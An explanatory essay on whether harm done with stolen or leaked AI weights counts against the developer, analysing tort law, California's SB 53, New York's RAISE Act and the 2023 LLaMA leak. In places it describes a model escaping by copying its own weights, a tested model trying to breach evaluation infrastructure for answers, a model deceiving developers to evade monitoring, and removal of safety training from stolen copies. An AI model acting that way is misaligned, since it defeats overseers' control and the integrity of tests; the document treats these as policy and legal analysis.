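# Whether harm done with stolen or leaked AI model weights counts against the developer that trained the model

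## How model weights leave a developer, and what it means to count a harm

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, that the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it. Many leading companies keep their weights private and let customers use their models only over the internet, but they could not control how a stolen copy was used. If someone used a stolen copy to kill people, courts and regulators would have to decide whether the deaths count against the company that trained the model, even though it took no part in the attack and was itself the victim of a theft.

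SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most capable AI models, lists a developer's storage of a model among the activities from which a catastrophic risk can arise. In 2023, the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with selected researchers, leaked and spread across the internet.

### What the holder of a copy gets

A language model turns input text into output text through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A copy of the weights behaves exactly as the original does. Running it also requires suitable chips and software that applies the weights in the right order, but these are cheap compared with training. Copying the finished files costs almost nothing, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,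 2026).

While the weights are on the developer's own servers, customers send requests to the model and receive its answers through an API (application programming interface). The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or replace the model for every user at once. It can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine.

The developer also cannot get a leaked or stolen copy back. Once weights are public, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take them down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone who has already stored the files keeps them. If a stolen copy stays with one group, the police might seize the machine that holds it, but they could not know whether it was the only copy. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and a thief who values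 the flaw will not.

The loss of monitoring also makes it harder to prove later what happened. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to show that a particular model was involved if the attacker had downloaded it, because no API logged the use.

Some of a developer's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers on its servers, and these stay behind when the weights leave. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. These refusals are stored in the weights, so they travel with the copy, but whoever holds the weights can change them by training the model further. Bengio and colleagues report that people with the files can undo earlier safety training or tune the model for harmful work. Many users lack the skill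 or motive to do this, but a group that went to the trouble of stealing the weights presumably has both.

A partial exception is that a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and a thief has less to unlock. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. OpenAI used some techniques of this general kind in gpt-oss, whose weights it published in August 2025, and reported that versions retrained for harm did not reach its high capability thresholds. It is uncertain how well such defences would hold against a determined attacker. A company that expects to keep a model on its own servers also has less reason to accept a loss of useful abilities, so the models most worth stealing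 may have the least protection of this kind.

### Four routes out of the developer's control

The most obvious way for weights to leave a developer is theft. The thief may be an outsider, from an amateur hacker to a state intelligence service, or an insider with legitimate access to the systems that store the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

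Unlike a theft, a leak begins when the developer gives the weights to someone it trusts, such as a research group, a customer or a cloud company, and the recipient publishes them or passes them on. The developer chose who would receive the files and on what terms, so any complaint about its conduct will concern that choice more than its security against break-ins.

The model might also copy itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a company's safety staff fear that their newest system will soon be able to hack its way out of the secure research environment and copy itself to a remote data centre. There has since been at least one related incident. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* recounts a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that a model under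 evaluation tried to breach the institute's test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible task. It would be more serious if a model took its own weights. Such an escape would make responsibility harder to assign, since there is no human thief to blame.

In all three of these routes, the developer did not want the weights to spread. (Lawyers and engineers use "exfiltration" for both theft and escape, in which the weights leave without anyone's permission.) In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer deliberately puts the files online for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Researchers can then examine the model, and people who could never afford to train one can adapt it. But the files are outside anyone's control and their safeguards can be removed, much like stolen ones. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should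 be accountable when someone modifies an openly released model to do harm.

### Why distillation is a different kind of copying

News reports about AI theft often concern distillation rather than stolen weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a weaker model on those of a stronger one. Someone sends the stronger model many questions and trains the weaker one on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models.

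In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies drew billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges starting by the end of 2024. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a large amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3. The companies reportedly got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful research technique,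 but they object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

No file of weights left an American server in any of this. Moonshot produced Kimi-K3's weights in its own training runs, and it decided what else went into them and which safeguards to add. So when someone does harm with a distilled model, the original developer is the company that trained that model, even if some of the model's skill came from elsewhere. The remedies differ too. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and to share intelligence with one another. To prevent the theft of weights, a company needs secure hardware, buildings and staff.

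One worry also applies to distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House warning that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails. This is plausible, because the company copying the model collects only the answers it wants. But holding the original developer responsible for safeguards that the copying company never built would be a stretch.

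### Three ways to count sixty deaths

In a hypothetical case, thieves copy the weights of a leading model from its developer's servers. Two years later, a group that has obtained the copy uses it to plan an attack that kills 60 people. Saying that these deaths "count" against the developer could mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

A regulator would first ask whether the event meets a legal definition and who has to report it. Under SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises it, the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury, and a large developer must report it within 15 days of discovery. If the theft led to the 60 deaths, the developer would have to report it, however good its security was. A death toll above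 50 is not enough to meet the law's other main term, catastrophic risk, because the incident must also be of a listed kind. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) gives the list: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's evasion of control. A nerve gas attack would fit if the model helped to make the gas, but a bombing that killed as many people probably would not if people planned it with the model's help and carried it out themselves.

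The victims' families would ask about liability, meaning who must pay. In the United States this is mostly a matter of tort law, which lets injured people sue those who wronged them. The usual basis for liability is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The families would have to show that the developer did not take reasonable care with its security, and that the harm would not have happened if it had. For example, if the developer had failed to require a second employee's approval before anyone copied the weights, the families would need to argue that this rule would have stopped the theft. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is obvious.

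Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove that the developer was careless. People who cause harm through an activity subject to strict liability must pay for it however careful they were. These have traditionally been abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. No such rule clearly covers AI developers at present, and Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly does. He adds that the special rules for defective products, some of which impose strict liability, would not apply to stolen weights even if courts decided that AI models are products, because the developer never sold or distributed the stolen copy.

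The developer's lawyers would argue that the theft and the attack were a superseding cause, a later event that ends an earlier party's liability even where that party's negligence was a substantial factor in the injury. USLegal's *Superseding Cause Law and Legal Definition* lists what a plaintiff can prove to defeat this defence: that the later act did not legally cause the injury, that it was not intentionally harmful, or that the injury fell within the risk created by the defendant's negligence. In the invented case the attackers plainly caused the deaths and meant to, so the families would have to argue that the deaths fell within the risk the developer's negligence created. That argument depends largely on what the developer could have foreseen. Barbri, which prepares candidates for the American bar exams, explains that a foreseeable later act usually leaves the first party liable, while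 an extraordinary one breaks the chain of causation. A developer that had publicly warned that terrorists might steal its model would have trouble calling the attack extraordinary.

For a forecaster, by contrast, counting harm done with stolen weights means including theft among the ways a model might come to do harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) follows the European Union's AI Act in defining risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of theft is 5 percent and the chance that a stolen copy leads to an attack like this one is 2 percent. The chance of both is one in a thousand, so for an attack that kills 60 people the expected toll is 0.06 deaths. Better security that cut the chance of theft to 1 percent would reduce the toll to 0.012. Leaving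 theft out would set it to zero, which is hard to defend. Writers on catastrophic risk do include theft. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) names a stolen model, misused to speed up weapons development, as a possible source of catastrophic damage, and Wasil and colleagues list the theft of weights by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies for which the US government should prepare.

These answers can differ when the facts change slightly. If a foreign intelligence service gets past excellent security through a flaw that nobody knew about, the deaths are still reportable and the forecaster was still right to include theft, but a negligence suit should fail. If the security is dreadful but no one has stolen anything yet, there is no incident to report and nobody has grounds to sue, though the risk estimate should be at its highest. A harm that counts in one sense therefore may not count in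 the others, and anyone who argues from the forecast to negligence still has to show that the developer was at fault.

There are three main positions on liability. The strictest would hold the developer liable however the weights got out, because it chose to create something so dangerous. The legal basis for this view is Tech Policy Press's argument that advanced AI should be treated as an ultrahazardous activity, the category to which strict liability applies. A middle position, close to Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence, would hold the developer liable only if its security was careless. Others would almost never hold it liable, because the theft and the attack are crimes that other people chose to commit.

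## What SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act say about stolen weights

SB 53 defines which dangers a developer must plan for (catastrophic risks) and which events it must report to the state (critical safety incidents). The law does not decide between these positions on liability.

### Catastrophic risk, phrase by phrase

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the act. The act's definition of catastrophic risk begins with a "foreseeable and material" risk, which concerns what a developer could have known beforehand and how much the danger matters, not whether the developer was at fault. A company with excellent security still runs a foreseeable risk of theft if capable thieves want its weights. A large developer would also have trouble denying that it foresaw theft, because the act requires it to publish how it secures unreleased weights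 against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The risk must arise from "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". When a thief runs a stolen copy, that use is the thief's, not the developer's. The developer has not deployed the copy either, because the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and the developer made nothing available to the thief. Harm from a stolen copy can therefore come under the definition only through the developer's development or storage of the model.

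That activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. The act does not define the phrase, but a contributor need not be the only cause or even the main one, so the fact that a terrorist contributed more to an attack does not by itself rule out the developer's contribution. An early draft was stricter and required the developer's activity to "result in" the deaths.

The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from "a single incident". In July 2025 the bill still also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Dropping that wording could matter for theft, because a thief can use a stolen copy repeatedly. If a gang used one to attack 40 hospitals over a year and did $30 million of damage at each, the total would be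 $1.2 billion, but a court might treat the attacks as 40 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

The incident must also fall into one of the listed categories, which are help with weapons, an unsupervised attack or crime, and evasion of control. A model that thieves copy onto a hard drive does not meet the evasion category just because it has left its developer's control, since the model itself must do the evading.

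The act excludes some risks, including those from information that a model gives out if people could get it in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. A developer could therefore use this exclusion if a textbook contained the same information, but not if the only other source were a rival's model that anyone can download.

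### What "storage" might mean

The act defines "deploy" but not "storage". In a discussion of theft, the obvious reading is that a developer's storage contributed to the harm if thieves took the weights from a badly protected server. But the drafters may have been thinking of a model that escapes before its developer has deployed it, or they may just have wanted a list that covered everything a company does with a model.

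Reading "storage" to mean careless keeping of the weights fits the rest of the act well. Large developers must describe their security for unreleased weights, and exfiltration is a reportable incident, so the legislature clearly had theft in mind by the time it passed the bill. But well-guarded weights are in storage too, and if a foreign intelligence service steals them anyway, storing them contributed to the harm in the same causal sense as if they had been unguarded. The act's opening findings mention "due care", but only in "development and deployment". If "storage" covers theft at all, it seems to cover it however good the security was.

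The escape reading has some support in the list of things a model must do, which includes evading control, and in the July analysis's point that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. The practical weakness of this reading is that a stored model is a file, which does nothing until somebody runs it. A model must be running to escape, whether for a test or for the company's own work, and the act already covers that with the words "development" and "use".

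The catch-all reading is hard to refute. Courts usually try to avoid treating any word of a statute as redundant, but a catch-all need not be redundant. If "storage" means keeping a model in any way at all, it includes keeping it where thieves can reach it, so this reading also covers stolen copies.

The bill's history does not settle the matter. The word "storage" was in the bill by 27 February 2025, in the version that AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves. That version's definition of "critical risk", the forerunner of catastrophic risk, covered a developer's "development, storage, or deployment" of a model. But the bill then mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. It contained no reporting duty or security rules and did not mention model weights.

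"Use" was missing from that list, which somewhat supports the escape reading. A company might have finished training a model and be running it in-house without having deployed it, and "storage" was arguably the closest word for that stage. But reading "storage" to cover careless keeping of the weights also fit the early bill. The bill protected employees who told the authorities that their employer's activities posed a critical risk, and employees are the people most likely to notice badly protected weights.

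In April the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) set out the definition twice without commenting on the word "storage". By July the drafters had added "use", along with duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Assembly committee's analysis spends several paragraphs on the definition but discusses only the size of the harm and the list of dangerous capabilities. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, gave examples of a critical safety incident at an Assembly hearing, which CalMatters transcribed. He listed loss of control, biological weapon threats and major cyberattacks, but did not mention theft.

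Most likely, someone wrote a broad list early on and nobody had a reason to revisit it. If so, stolen copies fall within the definition, because the wording is broad enough to cover them and nothing in the act excludes them. The word "storage" supports little beyond this, and in particular it is not good evidence that California meant to blame developers for thefts.

The meaning of "storage" matters less when someone is injured, because exfiltration that leads to injury is listed separately among the reportable incidents. It matters more when the harm is to property. Suppose a stolen copy carries out a $2 billion cyberattack on its own, without injuring anyone. The exfiltration entry does not apply, so the developer has to report the attack only if its own activity contributed to a catastrophic risk. California could still argue that training the model was enough of a contribution, without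 relying on "storage".

### Whether a stolen copy is still the developer's model

Under the act, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", regardless of who possesses the model. That person must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". An incident that includes the exfiltration of weights fits that description even if the thief's copy no longer counts as the developer's model, because the weights taken were the developer's.

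Someone who steals a model's weights does not take on the developer's duties. The definition of a developer covers people who have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train the model, and retraining a stolen model to stop it refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. In an ordinary theft, then, only the company that trained the model has a duty to report.

Whether a retrained copy is still a "frontier model" is a harder question, but on a plain reading it is. The definition covers any foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, and an altered copy is still a product of that training. The act also counts later modifications that "the developer applies" towards the total, which might suggest that changes by other people produce a different model. But this provision only adds computing power to the total, and nothing in it resets the count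 when somebody else makes changes.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, asked for an explicit exception to SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, quotes their request that a developer's duties should not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". They were writing about businesses that adapt a model legitimately, but a thief is also an unaffiliated party. The bill was last amended on 5 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly passed it on 12 September and the Senate agreed the next day, so the exception was never added. Legislatures leave things out for many reasons, including lack of time, so this is only modest evidence that modified copies count.

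A thief could also use distillation, training a small new model from scratch on the stolen model's answers. The new model would probably fall below the computing threshold.

A stolen copy could also stop meeting the definition of "frontier model" if the definition changed. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". If the legislature raised the threshold to keep up with the newest systems, a model stolen years earlier might no longer qualify, though it would be just as useful to the group that had it.

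### When a theft becomes reportable

Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a frontier model's weights without authorisation is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A leak that causes such harm probably counts too, since a researcher who posts borrowed weights online, for example, had permission to hold them but not to share them.

The injury requirement was added late. In July 2025 the bill treated unauthorised access and exfiltration as critical safety incidents even if no one was harmed. The September analysis lists the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". As a result, a developer that discovers that its best model has been stolen does not have to report it under this entry until someone dies or is injured.

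Another late change may have weakened the act's emergency rule. When a developer learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously hurt someone, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Wiener agreed to a rule of this kind in July, when theft alone still counted as a critical safety incident, so the rule would have applied to a developer that learned thieves were about to use its model in an attack. Now a theft counts only once it has injured someone, so the rule, read literally, no longer covers that case.

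The legislature probably didn't want this. The September analysis gives an example of an emergency report: detecting that a model "helped develop a bioweapon", which would ideally happen before anyone released the weapon. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally, so a judge might read the rule more broadly. A sensible company would call the police whether or not the rule required it.

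The act's list of reportable incidents also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This applies even if no one is injured. If a model tricked its developer's monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server, the company would probably have to report it within 15 days. The company would not have to report a spy copying the same weights if no one was hurt as a result.

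The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly. It includes exfiltration that results in death, injury or "damage to, or loss of, property", and it covers any foundation model, even one below the computing threshold. This definition mainly serves to identify the employees the whistleblower part protects, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, and it does not create a second reporting duty. An engineer who guards weights against theft for financial gain might therefore be protected even though the company would never have to report that kind of theft.

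### Five invented cases

In each of these cases, thieves have taken the weights of a frontier model from its developer's servers.

| What happened next | Exfiltration that led to death or injury? | Catastrophic risk come true? | Must the developer report it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No known use of the copy | No | No | No |
| 3 deaths | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exactly 50 deaths | Yes | No | Yes |
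| 60 deaths from a weapon built with the copy's expert-level help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $2 billion of damage and no injuries, from a cyberattack that people steered | No | No | No |

The most likely kind of theft is one after which no one is known to have used the weights, and the developer does not have to disclose it. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, so a company that knew of the theft and kept assuring the public that its weights were safe would risk violating the law.

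If a stolen model caused three deaths, the developer would have difficulty finding out, because it receives no logs from a stolen copy. The reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, which includes the deaths as well as the theft. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports, so a victim's family could report the incident first. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

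The threshold is "more than 50 people", counting the dead and the seriously injured together. Fifty deaths alone would fall one short, but one seriously injured survivor would bring the total to 51. An attack that killed exactly 50 people and seriously injured nobody else would be very unusual. The developer has to report the attack whether or not it meets the threshold.

The case with 60 deaths qualifies in two ways. For the catastrophic-risk route, the danger must also have been foreseeable, and the copy must have given the attackers help they could not have found in a library.

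The developer would not have to report the $2 billion cyberattack, even though the damage is twice the threshold, because the act counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If the thieves had given the model a target and left it to work alone, the same damage would have been reportable. In July the bill still covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included this attack. The developer will often be unable to tell whether the model acted alone, because only the attackers know how closely they supervised it.

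### What follows from counting

The developer must report the event to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, giving the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts by then, but the act lets it file an amended report later. Every frontier developer has this duty, including those that don't count as "large" because their yearly revenue is $500 million or less.

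Only large developers face the act's civil penalties. They can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident or for breaking their own frontier AI framework, the safety plan that the act requires them to publish. They can be penalized for breaking the framework even if nobody ever uses the stolen copy. For example, if a company's framework said that two employees would approve every transfer of weights, and thieves got in because the company had dropped that practice, the attorney general could sue the company for breaking its framework.

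If the developer in the 60-death case had followed its plan and reported on the tenth day, it would owe nothing under SB 53. The act provides no damages for the catastrophe itself and no way for victims to claim them. Wiener intended this. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one message announcing the July amendments with "No liability". His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have fined a developer whose model caused deaths up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

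SB 53 leaves existing legal rights and remedies unchanged, so the families can still sue for negligence, and the company cannot defeat their claim just by showing that it complied with the act.

### New York's first version and its second

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was originally stricter about theft. The text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required developers to report any theft, misappropriation, accidental release or escape of model weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". They had 72 hours to do so after learning of the incident, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

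This text would probably have required developers to report all five invented cases when the weights were stolen, rather than after the deaths. Whether a theft alone demonstrates increased risk would have been open to argument. If the model could give expert-level help with a nerve agent, losing it to unknown criminals would surely raise the risk. If the thief was a bored employee and the police recovered the only laptop holding the weights within an hour, the theft might not.

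In other respects the signed text was narrower than SB 53. "Critical harm" meant 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, so the 60-death attack would not itself have qualified. The harm had to come from a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model. Like SB 53, the text did not define "storage", but the term is easier to connect with theft in New York's version because a clause on harm by other people mentions "security measures" that might have prevented the harm.

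The signed text of the RAISE Act was also more explicit than SB 53 about when responsibility for a model passed from its trainer to someone else. If the trainer transferred full intellectual property rights and kept none, the recipient became the responsible developer. A thief acquires no such rights, so the company that trained a stolen model remained responsible for it.

New York amended the law in 2026, before the reporting duty began. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the amended version, which closely follows California's wording. The threshold is now more than 50 people, and theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)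 gives the new maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million.

Both states considered making developers report thefts of weights that hadn't hurt anyone, and both dropped the idea. This seems a real loss. An early report would let the police look for the copy, and warn other companies about the method of attack, while a disaster could still be prevented. A report after the deaths mostly helps the investigators. The strongest objection is secrecy, since a file describing how thieves beat a company's security would be worth stealing. The trade groups made a similar objection to sending California summaries of internal risk assessments. But both states already exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and if they can be trusted with reports of fatal thefts, they can presumably be trusted with reports of other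 thefts.

### Changes since, and incidents so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and has already drawn complaints that it is too narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that the act had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The act probably didn't cover the hack because loss of control over a model, like theft, counts only when it causes death or injury. In August, OpenAI had asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November, the governor announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Restoring the July 2025 wording on exfiltration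 would be a much smaller change.

Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third to enact a law on frontier AI, and Chip Dispatch reports that the law takes effect in 2027. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit in November to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Because New York copies California's definitions, California's interpretation of them matters outside the state. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes the same point about how California implements SB 53.

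Federal law could override both state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems as of 4 November 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). Even without preemption, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, provided the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

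Reports of theft under SB 53 are confidential, so the public cannot look up whether any developer has filed one. The Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries beginning on 1 January 2027, but these will combine incidents and omit company names. They need not include a theft that has injured nobody.

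## The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

The best-known case of a company losing control of a language model's weights predates SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, someone posted the files on a public message board. The files leaked by or through a recipient, so the case is little evidence of how well a company can keep intruders out of its servers. It does show how quickly weights spread once they are public, and whom politicians then blamed.

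Meta had announced the model on 24 February. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes four versions, ranging from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Few researchers outside the big companies could afford to train or run large models, and Meta hoped that smaller ones would let more people study problems such as bias and invented facts. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for a copy. Meta decided case by case, and its licence allowed only noncommercial use, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". But Meta also wrote in the announcement that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and this ambiguity later caused the company trouble.

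The leaked weights were valuable. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. They also reported that it could run on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. At the time, OpenAI and Google let the public use their newest models only through a website or an API.

### How the weights spread

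The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the leak to 3 March, when a torrent of the model's files appeared on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that the poster used the name "llamanon" and that somebody then asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page for LLaMA, supposedly to save bandwidth. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official copy and told The Verge that they matched.

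Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, did much to spread the weights further. According to an interview transcript that he posted online as shawwn (2023), the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working link to Meta's own server. It was apparently the link that Meta had sent to whoever leaked the model. Presser publicised it, and strangers could download LLaMA directly from Meta until the company shut the link off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that charged nothing for downloads. He assumes that thousands of people got the model this way.

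Meta reacted to the link about as fast as it could, but this made almost no difference, because one enthusiast with a complete copy undid the company's work before morning by sharing it. A thief who wanted the weights for himself would have had no reason to share them, so a leak can be worse than a theft in that respect.

The files also became easier to use. At first, even the smallest version needed close to 30 gigabytes of GPU memory, but according to Analytics India Magazine, people got LLaMA running on a single gaming graphics card over the following weekend.

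The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the leaker as an unknown person to whom Meta had given access. Presser agreed, and thought Meta could find the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with the links it had sent out. This would identify the recipient whose link was used, but that person might have passed it to a friend or lost it to a hacker. Meta refused to tell The Verge where the leak had come from.

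In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak. The spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. The following Monday, Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that Meta would keep sharing its models with approved researchers.

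Meanwhile Meta was asking websites to take the files down. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, the original and other users' copies, because the firm alleged that all or most of the copies infringed too. The leak was 17 days old by then, and the notice did not affect the torrent.

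The notice asserts that nobody may reproduce or distribute LLaMA without Meta's written permission. A lawyer for someone harmed by a leaked copy might cite this as proof that Meta still regarded the copies as its own. I doubt this argument would succeed, since the owner of a stolen car can demand it back without accepting blame for the thief's driving.

### The senators' case against Meta

On 6 June, three months after the leak, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They wrote on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), which they led. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that the full model "appeared on BitTorrent" within days, "regrettably, but predictably". They did not criticise the person who put it there.

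The senators blame Meta's decision to give researchers the complete model, with "seemingly minimal" protections, when it could have let them use LLaMA on its own servers. In their view, Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread widely and must have expected some people to abuse it. The senators argue that Meta ought to have assessed the risk of broad distribution, "even if unauthorized", before sharing the weights, because nobody could withdraw them afterwards. They saw no sign of any meaningful assessment. The research paper and the documentation published with the model included measurements of bias but little about deliberate abuse.

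The senators also complained about how the model behaved. ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA wrote it. This complaint is weaker because LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. Even if Meta had trained it to refuse, people with a leaked copy might soon have undone that training.

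"Should have known" is the language of negligence, and the senators have the stronger argument on foreseeability. Meta was sending complete copies of the weights to outsiders it could not supervise. Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaker left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracking down leakers. If so, Meta had foreseen a leak and taken one precaution, which could only help identify the leaker afterwards.

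Meta's best defense is that it had shared earlier language models in the same way, and Vice called the LLaMA leak the first time a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. A company can reasonably rely somewhat on a method that has worked before. But LLaMA was unusually attractive to hobbyists because it was good for its size and cheap to run, and Meta knew this because it had advertised those qualities.

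It is much less clear whether a proper risk assessment would have changed the decision. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, argued in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* that releasing LLaMA openly was not an unacceptable risk. The model was smaller and less capable than the best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than those that open-source groups had already published. Meta might have assessed the risks carefully in February, concluded that the weights would probably leak and that the damage would be modest, and gone ahead. The senators could still fairly complain that Meta had not shown its reasoning. A negligence suit would need more, including an injured person, and the senators name nobody injured by the leaked copy.

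They also hinted that Meta had not minded losing control, noting that its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. If Meta had wanted everyone to have LLaMA, the leak would in effect have been an open-weight release. The takedown notices and the quick closing of the download link count against this. In July Meta published the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. This suggests that Meta was comfortable with public weights by then, but does not show that it had welcomed the leak in March.

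Other people saw Meta as the wronged party. Stella Biderman, director of the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably damage trust between companies and academics. If people did not respect "good faith attempts to disseminate technology", she argued, releasing anything would become harder. On this view, blaming the developer for a recipient's breach of trust mainly makes developers share less. The senators might have accepted that, since they asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API instead.

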